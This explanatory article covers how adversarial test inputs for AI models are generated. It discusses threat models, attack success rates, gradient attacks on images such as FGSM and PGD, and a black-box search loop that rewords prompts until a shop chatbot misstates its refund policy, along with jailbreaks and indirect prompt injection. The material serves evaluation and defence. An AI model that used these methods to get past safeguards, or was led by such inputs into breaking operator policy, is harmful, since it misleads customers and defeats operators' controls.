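# How adversarial test inputs for AI models are generated

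## What an adversarial test input is

An adversarial test input is an input designed to make an AI model fail. It may be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a typed message, or a web page that an AI agent reads during a task. Developers and outside evaluators build these inputs to learn where a model fails and how much effort it takes to make it fail. The model being tested is called the target model.

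Suppose a shop has a customer service chatbot that runs on a language model. The shop accepts returns within 30 days and refunds the card used for payment, and the chatbot must not tell anyone otherwise. An ordinary test would sample a few hundred questions from the shop's chat records and check the answers. An adversarial tester instead searches for a question that makes the chatbot misstate the policy, by trying a wording, reading the reply, and building the next wording on whatever brought the chatbot closer to a false statement.

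### Average loss and worst loss

Most machine learning assumes that the model doesn't affect the data it receives. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that spam breaks this assumption, because spammers rewrite their emails in response to the filter. Some learning methods of the time could handle data that changed over the years, but not data that changed in response to the classifier. Adversarial test inputs depend on the target model in the same way. If the shop replaces its chatbot, last month's customer questions are still as good a sample as before, but the adversarial inputs the tester found may no longer work, and the search has to start again.

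Small changes found by searching can cause far more errors than larger random changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two on images of handwritten digits. With random noise so heavy that a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%, but searched changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. One small network in the study had an error rate of 1.64% on its test images. Searched changes averaging 0.058, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised its error to 100%, while random noise of 0.1 produced an error of 0%. Szegedy and colleagues attribute the difference to failures sitting in low-probability "pockets" close to ordinary images, where random steps hardly ever land.

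Some notation makes the contrast exact. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer, $f(x)$ for the target model's output, and $L$ for the loss, here a number that grows as the output gets worse. An ordinary test estimates the average loss over the distribution from which inputs come:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

An adversarial test goes after the worst loss over an allowed set of inputs. In one common form, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, the allowed set is everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original input:

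$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

Here $D$ measures how far the changed input $x'$ is from $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. For each test item, one finds the most damaging allowed change, then averages the resulting losses over all items. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, subtracting this average from 1 gives the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the best possible attack. Customers' messages have no such natural distance, so for the chatbot the allowed set might be every message a customer could type. Since a chatbot may give different answers to the same message, its worst loss is the highest chance of a false refund statement that any single message produces.

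The shop learns from the average how many customers will hear something false, as long as future customers resemble the sampled ones. That condition can easily fail. Many testers let a language model play the customer, and *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias" in these simulated customers, which cooperate too readily to stand in for real people. The shop learns from the worst loss whether somebody who tries can get a false promise out of the chatbot, but not how often this happens on a normal day. A chatbot that errs on one ordinary question in fifty can have the same worst loss as one that errs on one in a hundred thousand.

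The average is also far easier to estimate, usually from a few hundred or a few thousand random items. Random sampling works poorly for rare errors, which Carlini and colleagues illustrate with a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who runs it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure ($1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001$), and so can hardly tell it from a system that never fails. A search can do better, but only if the tester can detect near misses and use them to guide it.

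Even a good search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, meaning that the model is at least this bad, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof, and most methods of proof have not scaled to large models. One false refund promise therefore proves that the chatbot can fail, but a week of searching without finding one doesn't prove that it can't. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to break a system and cannot, that is still strong evidence that no accident will break it either. This seems right, but failure by a weaker adversary is weaker evidence.

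### Origins

The study of such inputs began with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a spammer who knows everything about a filter could get a given email past it with the least effort. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption of complete knowledge unrealistic and gave methods for reverse-engineering a simple filter instead. For some years researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would resist attack. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe a 2013 detector of malicious PDF files. Its designers could get only 0.025% of their malicious test files past it and concluded that it was robust, but their attack was suited to simpler classifiers. Also in 2013, Biggio's group evaded complicated classifiers, including neural networks, by following the gradient, which lists how fast the classifier's score changes when each part of the input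 changes slightly.

Szegedy's group discovered the same thing independently in December 2013, while studying what image networks had learned, and coined the name "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and argued that an excellent score on a test set does not show that a classifier has learned the concepts behind the labels. Researchers turned to language models around 2019. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a gradient-guided search over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The aim is to find a short string that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever text comes with it. Some of these strings got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce racist text even when the user's own words were harmless.

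### What a threat model must fix

A threat model states what the tester may see and change, what resources the tester may use, and what counts as a failure. Without one, as Carlini and colleagues observe, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The shop's threat model might let the tester see only the chatbot's replies and type anything a customer could type, but not touch the chatbot's instructions or the order records. The tester might get 20 conversations to try to elicit each false statement on a list of goals. A conversation would count as a failure if the chatbot named a return period or refund destination that differed from the written policy. Changing any of these conditions may change the result.

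A white-box tester has the target model's weights and gradients, while a black-box tester has only its outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access further, according to whether the tester also gets the model's scores, such as the probability it gave to each possible token, or only the finished text. A shop that rents its model will often get only the text, while the company that trained the model has full access. A tester without full access can build the input against a substitute model and see whether it also works on the real one. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. For example, anyone who opens a shop's chat window knows that the chatbot reads text and has a refund policy to apply.

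Security researchers prefer the white-box setting, on the principle that a safe design should stay safe when outsiders know it. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, since an attacker who holds the weights can still attack without using them, but the converse does not hold. For language models, this argument is weaker in practice. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient methods unreliable on text and recommended searching over whole prompts. A white-box test that relies on a weak gradient method can therefore make a model look more robust than a black-box test by a resourceful attacker would.

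For images, the limit on permitted changes is usually numerical, such as "no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$". Schwinn and colleagues give two reasons for a limit. It can reflect what a real attacker could do unnoticed, and it keeps the test meaningful, since a tester with no limit could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the smallest change is the best one. Looking for the smallest change suits someone studying how sensitive a network is, they argue, but a security tester should look for the most damaging input within the limit, then repeat the test with larger limits and plot how accuracy falls.

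When testing a chatbot, the tester has to decide which text an attacker could manipulate. If it is only the user's own message, the typical attack is a jailbreak, an input that a user writes to get the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. If it includes other material the model reads, such as a product review or a note on an order, the tester can also try indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in that material to divert an AI agent from the user's task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also puts direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection in separate classes. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into promising a refund after the 30-day limit has written an adversarial input, but strictly speaking not a jailbreak, because the limit comes from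 the shop's instructions rather than the model's training.

**Number of attempts.** The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals for which the attack produced a failure. ASR@N allows N attempts per goal, and N can matter a great deal. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested airline service agents on 20 requests that the airline's policy forbids, with four conversations for each. They estimated the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts from $c$ successes in $n$ conversations:

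$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A request that succeeded in one of four conversations thus has a success rate of 25% at one attempt, 50% at two and 100% at four, all calculated from the same transcripts. Against an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, simulated customers who simply asked for something the policy forbade got it 42.5% of the time at one attempt and 57.5% at three. Simulated customers who first studied the policy and planned their approach succeeded 70.0% and 83.8% of the time. Nakash and colleagues conclude that testing with customers who simply ask makes an agent look safer than it is.

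Computing time belongs in the same category. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on it because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however much computation it took. A shop worried about attacks from bored customers could reasonably set a tighter limit.

**Definition of failure.** The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For an image classifier, the judge only has to compare two labels. Text is harder to judge because, as Schwinn and colleagues note, human raters disagree, many replies fall somewhere between refusing and complying, and no simple measure of distance between two texts captures their meaning. Before the test begins, the shop has to decide whether a reply such as "late refunds are sometimes possible" counts as a failure, or the tester will be tempted to decide afterwards. The shop also has to decide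 what counts as a failure when a customer lies. If the customer gives a false purchase date that the chatbot can't check, a promised refund may follow the policy exactly.

Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden action the attacker wanted. An attack that merely confuses the agent into doing nothing doesn't count, even though the agent has failed at its task. A program can therefore judge the attacks by comparing the agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones. The success rate also depends on which action is forbidden. It was 6.7% against GPT-4o when the attack targeted a plain retail rule, which was to authenticate customers before doing anything sensitive.

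The shop's chatbot only produces text, so a person or a program has to read its replies to judge whether an attack worked. Language models now do much of this judging, but Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which they were often only slightly better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the judge instead of the target, and they checked their own successes by hand.

Counting only failures would also give a good score to a chatbot that turned every customer away. To avoid this, *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for customer-service agents, pairs each of its 17 adversarial seed tasks with at least one legitimate task from the same situation. It includes four legitimate tasks for attempts to redirect a refund, because a shop may have several authorised ways of paying money back.

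Success rates from different threat models are therefore not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes this point about attacks in that field. Practical guidance reflects the same view. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software-security organisation OWASP, puts planning, reconnaissance and mapping the possible points of attack before any attempt to break the system.

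### The search loop

Once the threat model is in place, the tester's task is an optimisation problem. Biggio and Roli write it in a general form, which for a single input comes to

$$x^{\star} \in \arg\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} A(x', \theta)$$

In words: among all the inputs $x'$ that the permitted changes $\Phi$ can make out of $x$, find one with the highest attack score $A$, given what the attacker knows, $\theta$. Nobody can try every input, so nearly all methods approximate the answer with a loop. Nasr and colleagues describe it in four steps, which look like this for the shop:

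1. **Propose.** Write twenty ways of asking whether a purchase from 45 days ago still qualifies for a refund.
2. **Score.** Send each one to the chatbot and have the judge rate the reply, from 0 for a correct statement of the policy to 10 for a plain misstatement, with vague or hedged replies in between.
3. **Select.** Keep the three wordings with the highest ratings.
4. **Update.** Use them to steer the next round, by rewording them, combining them or adjusting whatever writes the proposals. Then go back to the first step, until a reply counts as a failure or the attempts run out.

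The in-between ratings make this a search. If the judge could answer only "failure" or "no failure", and all twenty wordings failed to fool the chatbot, the third step would have no information to work from. Spam researchers ran into this problem early. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a spam filter, sent himself one message 10,000 times with different random words added, and trained a second filter on the copies that got through, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, objected that a spammer learns very little this way if the filter blocks every copy. They proposed first finding two messages that differ by a single word, one that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Both are then close to the filter's dividing line, so adding a word to the blocked message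 shows immediately whether that word helps.

In their experiments, adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam. Adding up to 150 words per message, guessed from how often they occur in ordinary English and in spam, got half of the blocked spam through. With feedback from test queries to the filter, 30 words were enough.

A static attack uses a fixed set of inputs written before the attacker has seen the target model, such as a list of words drawn up by guesswork. An attack can be adaptive in either or both of two ways. In a defense-adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence under test. In an iterative-adaptive attack, the attacker revises the inputs after seeing the target's responses, as Lowd and Meek did with their queries. The strongest tests are usually adaptive in both ways. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to get past 12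 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers.

The families of methods differ mainly in what comes back from the target model and in what the tester does with it.

| Method family | Access it needs | Feedback it uses | What changes from round to round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of inputs (static) | None while writing the list | None | Nothing |
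| Following the gradient on images | White-box | Gradient of the loss for every pixel | The pixel values |
| Gradient-guided choice of words | White-box | Gradient for each token, then the loss of the candidate texts | One or a few tokens |
| Random variation | Black-box, final output only | The judge's verdict | A fresh random variant |
| Prompt-writing frameworks and attacker models | Black-box, text only | The target's reply and the judge's score | The next prompt |
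| Evolutionary search | Black-box, text only; the model's scores help | A score for each prompt in a pool | Which prompts stay in the pool and give rise to variants |
| Reinforcement learning | Black-box, text only; the model's scores help | A reward based on the judge's score | The weights of the attacker model |
| Human testers | Black-box, text only | Whatever the person notices in the reply | The person's next idea |

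White-box methods have the large advantage that they can find how the loss responds to every part of an input in one calculation. The digit images in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, for example, have 784 pixels each. A black-box tester could change the pixels one at a time, which would take 785 queries, including one for the unchanged image. A tester with the model's weights can get all 784 rates of change from a single backward calculation through the network.

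## Changing an image by following the gradient

Once a tester has the gradient for every pixel, they still have to decide how to distribute a limited amount of change across the image. For a linear model, the tester can calculate the most damaging change exactly.

### From a linear score to the fast gradient sign method

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose it answers "cat" when $s$ is positive and "dog" when $s$ is negative. The tester may add a change $\eta_i$ to each input, as long as no change is larger than $\epsilon$ in either direction. The score then moves by

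$$\sum_i w_i \eta_i$$

Each term depends only on its own $\eta_i$, so the tester can choose each change separately. To lower the score as far as possible, the tester decreases every input with a positive weight by the full $\epsilon$ and increases every input with a negative weight by the same amount, so $\eta_i = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Together, these changes lower the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights.

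With 100 inputs, weights of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the change to each input lowers the score by 0.005, for a total of 0.5. A score of 0.3 becomes −0.2, and the answer changes from cat to dog, although no input has changed by more than 0.05.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.05, the contributions are as large as before, but their signs are random and they mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $0.005 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.05$, so a fall from 0.3 to zero would be six standard deviations. At least 80 of the 100 tosses would have to go in the harmful direction, which has a probability of less than one in a billion.

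The chosen change shifts the score in proportion to $n$, while the random one typically shifts it in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, the chosen change would shift the score by 50 and the random one by 0.5. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a version of this for linear classifiers, which withstand random noise about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the worst-case change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) adds that even a limited search greatly reduces the size of the change needed. If the tester can search only a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the change has to be ten times as large as the worst-case one. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, purely random noise would have to be about 500 times as large as the worst-case change.

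A neural network is more than one weighted sum, but very close to a given image its loss is roughly linear in the pixels:

$$L(x+\eta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights. Since the tester wants to raise the loss, the best change under this approximation is

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. It calculates the gradient only once. A pixel with a slight effect on the loss changes as much as one with a strong effect, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one pixel less would not allow the others to change more.

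Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on several kinds of model, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10):

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax classifier (linear, one score per digit) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
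| Maxout network (a neural network) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks voting together | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| RBF network (confident only near stored points) | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on the unaltered digits. An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the altered digits, which are almost pure black and white. The CIFAR-10 figure is on a different scale because the researchers rescaled those pixels first.

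They also trained a maxout network on digits with random noise of $\pm\epsilon$ added to every pixel. FGSM still produced an error rate of 86.2%, only slightly lower than the 89.4% without the noise training. This fits the arithmetic above, since random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas the common guess in 2014 was that extreme non-linearity caused them. If networks are too linear, any large enough step roughly along the gradient should produce an adversarial image, so these images should fill broad regions rather than the small pockets that Szegedy's group had proposed. When Goodfellow's group moved an image steadily further in the FGSM direction, the wrong answers did hold over a wide range of $\epsilon$. If linearity is the cause,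 different models should also make the same mistakes. On images built against the maxout network that both it and a softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A much less linear RBF network agreed with the maxout network only 54.3% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner found more support in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and tracked the wrong class's logit, which is its raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, over 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) also proves that a gradient-based attack works on fully connected networks with random weights.

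But a direct test went against the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means the space of possible images divides into pieces and the network is exactly linear within each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found a way to list every piece that a straight line passes through. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same piece. Instead, the line between them crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction. For normally trained networks on one of the two image datasets, the line to the FGSM version crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random line.

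The explanation could still hold if neighbouring pieces had nearly the same slope. But Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average. Work on curvature supports this finding. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes networks as almost flat in most random directions and strongly curved in adversarial ones. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured the decision boundary, the surface where a network's answer changes, and also found it more curved in adversarial directions than in random ones.

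I would not discard the linear explanation entirely on this evidence.

The sum of many small effects still explains why changes too small to notice can move a score so far. The prediction of broad regions rather than isolated pockets has also held up. Paiton and colleagues searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular attack directions around each image and found the boundary close by throughout the space those directions span. But the claim that the network stays linear over the whole length of the attack fails. Carlini and Wagner's near-straight logits are compatible with this, because a score can climb steadily while the slopes for individual pixels keep changing. The difference in the number of pieces is also modest, and for about a quarter of the lines the random direction crossed at least as many.

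A linear model is not always vulnerable either. In the worked example, the attack would have failed by a wide margin if the starting score had been 3. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes the linear explanation on theoretical grounds. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) summarises two objections: linear classifiers often withstand such attacks, and the changes that fool them look very different from those that fool deep networks.

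A newer explanation is based on superposition, the overlap that results when a network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions. Because of this overlap, pushing the network along one concept's direction also moves others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks with known overlaps and calculated the best attack in advance. The changes that a gradient attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. They consider superposition sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also calls superposition at least one cause. Since the main toy network is linear, this work mostly explains where the harmful weights come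 from, and the damage still results from small effects adding up.

### Perturbation budgets in pixel values

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the tester move every value by up to 8 of these levels, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This is an L-infinity budget, which limits the largest single change and allows that change everywhere at once. An L2 budget limits the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images:

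$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values from 0 to 1 and gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.73. However, its L-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the 8/255 budget. An L2 budget therefore permits a few conspicuous changes that an L-infinity budget rules out. Carlini and Wagner note that neither distance is a perfect measure of what people see.

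### Many small steps

FGSM trusts the gradient at the original image for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a short step, calculates the gradient again and corrects its course. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

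Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ means "move to the nearest allowed image". With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Start.** Pick a random image within the budget. A pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103.
2. **Step.** Calculate the gradient at the current image and move each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The pixel goes to 105.
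3. **Project.** Return any pixel that has left the allowed range to its edge. After two more steps the pixel would reach 109, so it goes back to 108. Values below 0 or above 255 go back to those limits. Under an L2 budget, the tester instead shrinks the whole change until its length fits.
4. **Repeat.** Continue for a set number of steps. If the slope for the pixel changes sign, it turns round.
5. **Restart.** Run the procedure again from other random starting points and keep the most damaging image.

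Small steps help because the slopes change as the image changes, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements show. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first 3 levels and lowers it after that. FGSM brightens the pixel by all 8 levels and overshoots, while PGD ends up near 3. The pixels also affect one another, so the best direction for one may reverse once the others have changed.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared taking one gradient step with taking many, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the accuracy of Google's Inception v3 network at a budget of only 2 levels, but larger budgets up to 32 hardly lowered it further. The paper's iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start, made finer changes and fooled the network more often than FGSM at all budgets below 48.

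The number of steps also affects how robust a model appears. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on attacked images, a defense called adversarial training. At a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 56.1% under FGSM, to 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and to 45.8% with 20. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. Restarting the attack from different points lowered accuracy further. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, 100 steps from one starting point left an accuracy of 91.8%, and using 20 starting points reduced it to 89.3%.

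Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing images with much higher loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated images with far higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

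Later evidence supports the conjecture fairly well. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image. It scored each attack against the smallest successful change that any of them had found, with 100% as a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity distances, FGSM scored 62.9% and a version of Kurakin's iterative method scored 94.6%. APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size and is part of the AutoAttack test suite, scored 97.5%.

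### Choosing the wrong answer

The attacks so far are untargeted: any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the tester picks the wrong answer $t$ in advance and lowers the loss for it, which reverses the sign of the step:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks matters on ImageNet, because an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for each image, so that a dog might be labelled an aeroplane.

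Targeted attacks are harder, and they show most clearly what a single step cannot do. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 with each method, searching for the smallest L-infinity change that worked. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average size of the successful changes on a scale from 0 to 1, where one pixel level is about 0.004:

| Method | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely class |
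|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the highest loss within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces the target class. A direct search is difficult because the network's answer flips abruptly and gives no sign of progress before it does. They replaced the answer with a quantity that shrinks gradually as the target class catches up:

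$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. If "cat" has a logit of 5 and the target "dog" has 2, then $f$ is 3, and it reaches zero when the two logits are equal.

The constant $c$ sets the weight given to closing this gap relative to keeping the change small. Suppose only one pixel can change, $\kappa$ is 0, and each increase of 0.1 in the pixel reduces the gap by 1, so that $f = 3 - 10\delta$ until the gap closes. Minimising $\delta^2 + c(3-10\delta)$ gives $\delta = 5c$. With $c = 0.03$, the search stops at 0.15, halfway to closing the gap, and the model still classifies the image as a cat. With $c = 0.06$, it reaches 0.3, where the two classes have equal scores.

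In a real network, too large a $c$ is also a problem, because the first steps then move the image towards the target class with little regard for distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the whole search with different values of $c$, using a form of binary search to find the smallest one that works.

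The confidence margin $\kappa$ determines how far past the tie the search goes. At $\kappa = 0$, it stops when the target class ties, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that another slight change to such an image may undo the error. At $\kappa = 4$, the search favors a larger lead until dog is 4 ahead of cat. This takes a larger change, but the image is more likely to fool a second network too.

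Using logits instead of probabilities matters because a confident network gives the wrong classes probabilities so close to zero that their gradients almost vanish. This effect, a form of gradient masking, was largely how defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses logits, succeeded against defensive distillation on every image they tried.

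A search for the smallest change gives a distance for each image, so the tester can calculate robust accuracy at any budget. If four images need changes of 2, 5, 9 and 12 levels, robust accuracy at a budget of 8 is 50%. A fixed-budget attack has to be run again for each new budget. But the Carlini and Wagner attack was about ten times slower than the iterative gradient sign method. For a tester who already knows the budget, PGD is more direct, and it need not be weaker. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss on their hardened CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 45.8% with the ordinary loss.

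### Sound, and images for multimodal models

A sound recording is also a long list of numbers, so the same methods apply once the tester has a suitable loss. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed them as a phrase of their choice. They could start with speech or other sounds, and could also make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing. As *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) explains, they measured the change in decibels and used a loss that compares a recording with a target phrase without requiring the position of each letter in the recording. One FGSM-style step was not enough, because the successful recordings were too far from the originals for the linear approximation to hold. The altered recordings did not work when played through a loudspeaker, because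 they had to reach the recogniser intact.

Multimodal models take images along with text and reply in text. The tester picks a target text and uses the token-forcing loss, which is the negative log probability that the model produces that text. To score a target of several tokens at once, the tester feeds the model the earlier target tokens and averages the loss over all positions. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes a typical set-up, which runs targeted PGD on the pixels with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, a step size of 0.5/255 and at most 500 steps.

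Small budgets can greatly lower these models' scores. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a model with the standard CLIP image encoder averaged 54.55 points on questions about unaltered images, 14.04 at a budget of 4/255 and 12.48 at 8/255. Making a model produce one particular text can be much harder. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports an attempt to make Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, caption 200 ordinary photographs as "A coconut." with a budget of 16/255. The attack first shifted the image encoder's output towards the target and then refined the change with the full captioning prompt. It succeeded on 38 photographs. On another 9, the first-stage loss fell below the researchers' threshold, but the caption the model generated did not mention a coconut.

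## Checking whether a gradient attack was strong enough

The attempt to make Qwen2.5-VL caption photographs as "A coconut." failed on 162 of the 200. For each of these, either no change within the budget would have produced that caption, or the search missed one that would have. Both cases count as failed attacks, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure.

Some searches fail because they are too short. Others fail because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding harmful changes even though such changes exist.

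### How a gradient can vanish

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat a logit of 10 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". This corresponds to a probability of about 0.000045 for dog. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$\nabla_x L = p_{\text{dog}}\,\big(\nabla_x z_{\text{dog}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{cat}}\big)$$

The factor $p_{\text{dog}}$ is small, but PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack still works.

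Multiplying all the classifier's outputs by 100 leaves every prediction the same, since the largest output is still the largest. But the margin of 10 becomes 1,000, and the probability of dog becomes about $\exp(-1000)$, or $10^{-434}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD leaves the image where it started. A tester would conclude that the model is robust, even though every image that fooled the original classifier also fools this one.

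*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack far more damaging.

### Defenses that relied on masking

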